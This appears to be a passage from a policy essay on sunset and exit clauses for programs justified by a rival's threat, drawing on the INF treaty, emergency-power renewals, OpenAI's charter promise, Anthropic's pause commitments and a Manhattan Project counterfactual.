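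Talks resumed in March 1985, as Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He insisted for a time on linking any agreement to limits on Reagan's missile defence program, then dropped the demand in February 1987. On 8 December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. No cruise missiles ever reached the Dutch base, and by 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, with each side inspecting the other.

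### Why the offer worked

The condition covered weapons that satellites and inspectors could count. It also gave Moscow a reason to act, because the American missiles would arrive if Moscow did nothing. Moscow gave up its missiles under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons. Three earlier Soviet leaders had faced much the same pressure without doing so, which suggests that the offer probably needed Gorbachev, and NATO could not have planned for him in 1979. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* instead attributes the outcome to Soviet weakness. It argues that Moscow could neither keep up with NATO's technology nor give up its missiles, although Moscow did give them up.

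On the Western side, the main obstacle was the missiles' second purpose. In the 1979 communiqué, NATO said that its long-range nuclear forces in Europe were ageing and included no land-based missiles, and that there was a gap in its range of nuclear options. Many European officials also wanted American missiles in their countries to tie the United States to their defence. Those reasons would remain after the last SS-20 had gone, and when Gorbachev accepted zero, NATO's departing military commander, General Bernard Rogers, publicly objected. West Germany also had to agree to give up its 72 older Pershings. But Reagan's promise mattered most at this point. He had been offering zero in public for nearly six years, so he could hardly refuse it, even though some of his own side had come to value the weapons.

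The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but started again in 1987, pointing to the much larger Soviet stockpile. On 1 June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev agreed to end production and reduce each country's stockpile to 5,000 tons, with inspections. The agreement never took effect because the two governments did not settle the inspection rules before a worldwide ban superseded it in 1993. The United States never resumed production, but the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russian laboratories had continued developing new nerve agents, later known as Novichok. An exit condition that covers only production allows research to continue, and research is much harder for outsiders to detect.

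### What happens when a sunset date arrives

A sunset clause avoids arguments about whether the rival has stopped, because everyone can agree on the date. Governments have used such clauses mostly for emergency and surveillance powers, which they also justify by pointing to a threat.

| Power | Original limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American national emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year unless the president renews it | Renewed every year, and still in force more than 45 years later |
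| British Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months | Renewed or re-enacted until a permanent law replaced it in 2000 |
| 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in March 2020 after several extensions |
| American surveillance of foreigners abroad (Section 702), 2008 | End of 2012 | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |
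| Canadian powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, 2001 | Early 2007 | Expired after a vote of 159 to 124; restored in 2013 |
| American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, 1994 | September 2004 | Expired |

These cases are well known, so they cannot give a reliable rate of renewal. The record of American national emergencies is closer to complete. Presidents have declared more than 80 since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, and about half were still in force in 2025. Some renewals were surely justified, since a danger can last longer than expected.

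Whether a power expires seems to depend on what renewal requires. A president can extend an emergency by signing a notice. The 1976 law also told Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but for more than 40 years neither chamber did. When both voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. The powers that expired needed a new majority vote to continue. The two PATRIOT Act powers lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms, not because anyone had concluded that terrorism was over.

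Weapons programs already have a weak kind of sunset clause, because Congress votes on their funding every year. Congress used those votes to keep the V-22 alive against the defense secretary's wishes. If a program has a strong constituency, annual votes give its supporters repeated chances to save it.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Some AI companies have written exit conditions for themselves. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

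A company in second place has the most to gain from cutting corners, since it can win only by hurrying. Promising to join the leader removes that incentive, which lets the leader take more care. The promise is also easier to make while AGI looks far away.

However, OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was close to building AGI and cared enough about safety, and it now has a large financial stake in the answer. Rivals also hide how close they are. Sam Altman has raised a different objection, that nobody should control AGI alone. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that he compared it to a "ring of power" and said the solution was to share the technology widely. Someone who believes this has a principled reason not to help one project finish first, but this reason also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

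The promise's status is unclear. Euronews reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's new principles no longer included it, but the charter was still on the company's website that June. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a campaign against OpenAI's planned restructuring, lists the promise as surviving along with the rest of the charter. OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on the promise without formally withdrawing it.

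OpenAI now prefers rules that apply to everyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its leaders proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being put "at a competitive disadvantage". This answers the main objection to acting alone, but a shared standard has no effect until other companies accept it.

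### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made pausing training depend on the company's own safety work instead of on a rival. Anthropic said in its announcement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

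The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it must delay its work in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
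- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. It must then delay until it matches them.

The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change wrote that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The new condition resembles the prudential rule, since a company with a long lead risks less by waiting.

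Critics thought they had been promised more. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such company promises worthless. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that when the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments, Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions it had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a binding promise is meant to hold even when the company no longer wants to keep it.

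The new condition is also weakest when rivals are closest, which is when Anthropic expects companies to be most careless. Anthropic doesn't say how long a "significant lead" is. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, so if a significant lead means a year, Anthropic may never have one.

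The definition of a "highly capable" model has been hard to settle too. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified this in April and revised it again in July. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model would not count merely for greatly speeding up research if other obstacles kept overall progress at the same pace. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasons for the revisions look honest, but it makes them itself. The chief executive and a member of staff propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission.

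Anthropic can still stop when its policy does not require it, as Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly in April. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The six-week delay was a real sacrifice, since it equals nearly half of a three-month lead, but nothing obliges the company to do it again.

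Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. Only the first reason depends on a rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asked him whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. If he would not, something other than the race with China keeps his company going.

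### The parts of a workable clause

These cases suggest that a clause needs five parts:

1. **An observable trigger.** It should name something outsiders can count or inspect, as the Dutch did with SS-20s. It should also say in advance how thorough a search must be, so that nobody can raise the standard after a search finds nothing.
2. **A judge outside the program.** The judge needs access to the secrets and no stake in the answer. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the judge runs the department that wants the weapon. Amodei proposes regulators who could block training as well as releases, and evaluators working inside the companies. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.
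3. **Ending as the default.** Money should stop unless the judge finds that the threat remains, and renewal should take more than one official's signature.
4. **Support for those who lose by it.** Workers and towns may need payments like those in Sapolsky and Gholz's buyout plan. Officials may need assurance that nobody will punish them for having started a program that turned out to be unnecessary.
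5. **Fresh approval for any new rationale.** Sponsors may propose another reason to continue, but they should have to defend it as they would a new program, to people who can refuse. They may count only the remaining cost.

A rival who knows what triggers a clause like this can try to fake it. The Soviet Union might have hidden missiles in 1987 if the treaty had not allowed inspections. A government that fears such deception could have the trigger reduce the program to a hedge instead of closing it. A clause can also lead sponsors to rush to finish the program before the judge reports.

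### The Manhattan Project in December 1944

Suppose that when Roosevelt approved the full bomb project in December 1942, he had ordered it to end if Germany proved to have no plant able to make bomb material. By December 1944, the Alsos findings from Strasbourg would have been good grounds for deciding that the condition was met. Groves would have objected that the Allies had not yet searched Germany itself. If Roosevelt had specified in the order what evidence would be enough, Groves would have had to argue against a written standard instead of setting his own. If that standard had required the capture of German sites, the decision would have waited until about April 1945, when only about a tenth of the project's spending before Hiroshima remained.

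Finding an independent judge would have been harder. Groves had chosen the scientists who did the searching, and he tried to limit who heard their results. Most of Congress did not know that the project was building a bomb. But Byrnes suggested a review by outside scientists only three months later, so a small panel sworn to secrecy was conceivable.

A rule ending the bomb project by default would have forced Stimson to go back to Roosevelt for permission to continue. He would almost certainly have got it, because the bomb might shorten the war with Japan and finishing it would cost little compared with the fighting. Payments to workers would have made little difference, since many were leaving anyway. The leaders' fear of an inquiry mattered more, and a promise that Congress would not treat an early end as a failure might have made it easier for them to consider stopping.

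The clause would therefore probably not have stopped the bomb in 1944. Its main effect would have been to make officials state in writing, in a request for fresh approval eight months before Hiroshima, that they now wanted the bomb for use against Japan, and perhaps also for an advantage over the Soviet Union. Someone at the approval meeting could have asked about a demonstration or a warning while there was still plenty of time to plan one. Secrecy would still have kept most of the scientists who had joined to stop Hitler from learning the new purpose.

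The same clause would have applied with more force in September 1945. Japan had surrendered and no other country had a bomb, but the spending continued. Sponsors could no longer say that more soldiers would die with each day of delay. They would have had to justify building more bombs to counter rivals that did not yet have any, and to do so before a Congress that now knew what it was paying for. Congress debated the project for much of the following year, before the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put it under a civilian commission, but most of the debate was about who should control the program.
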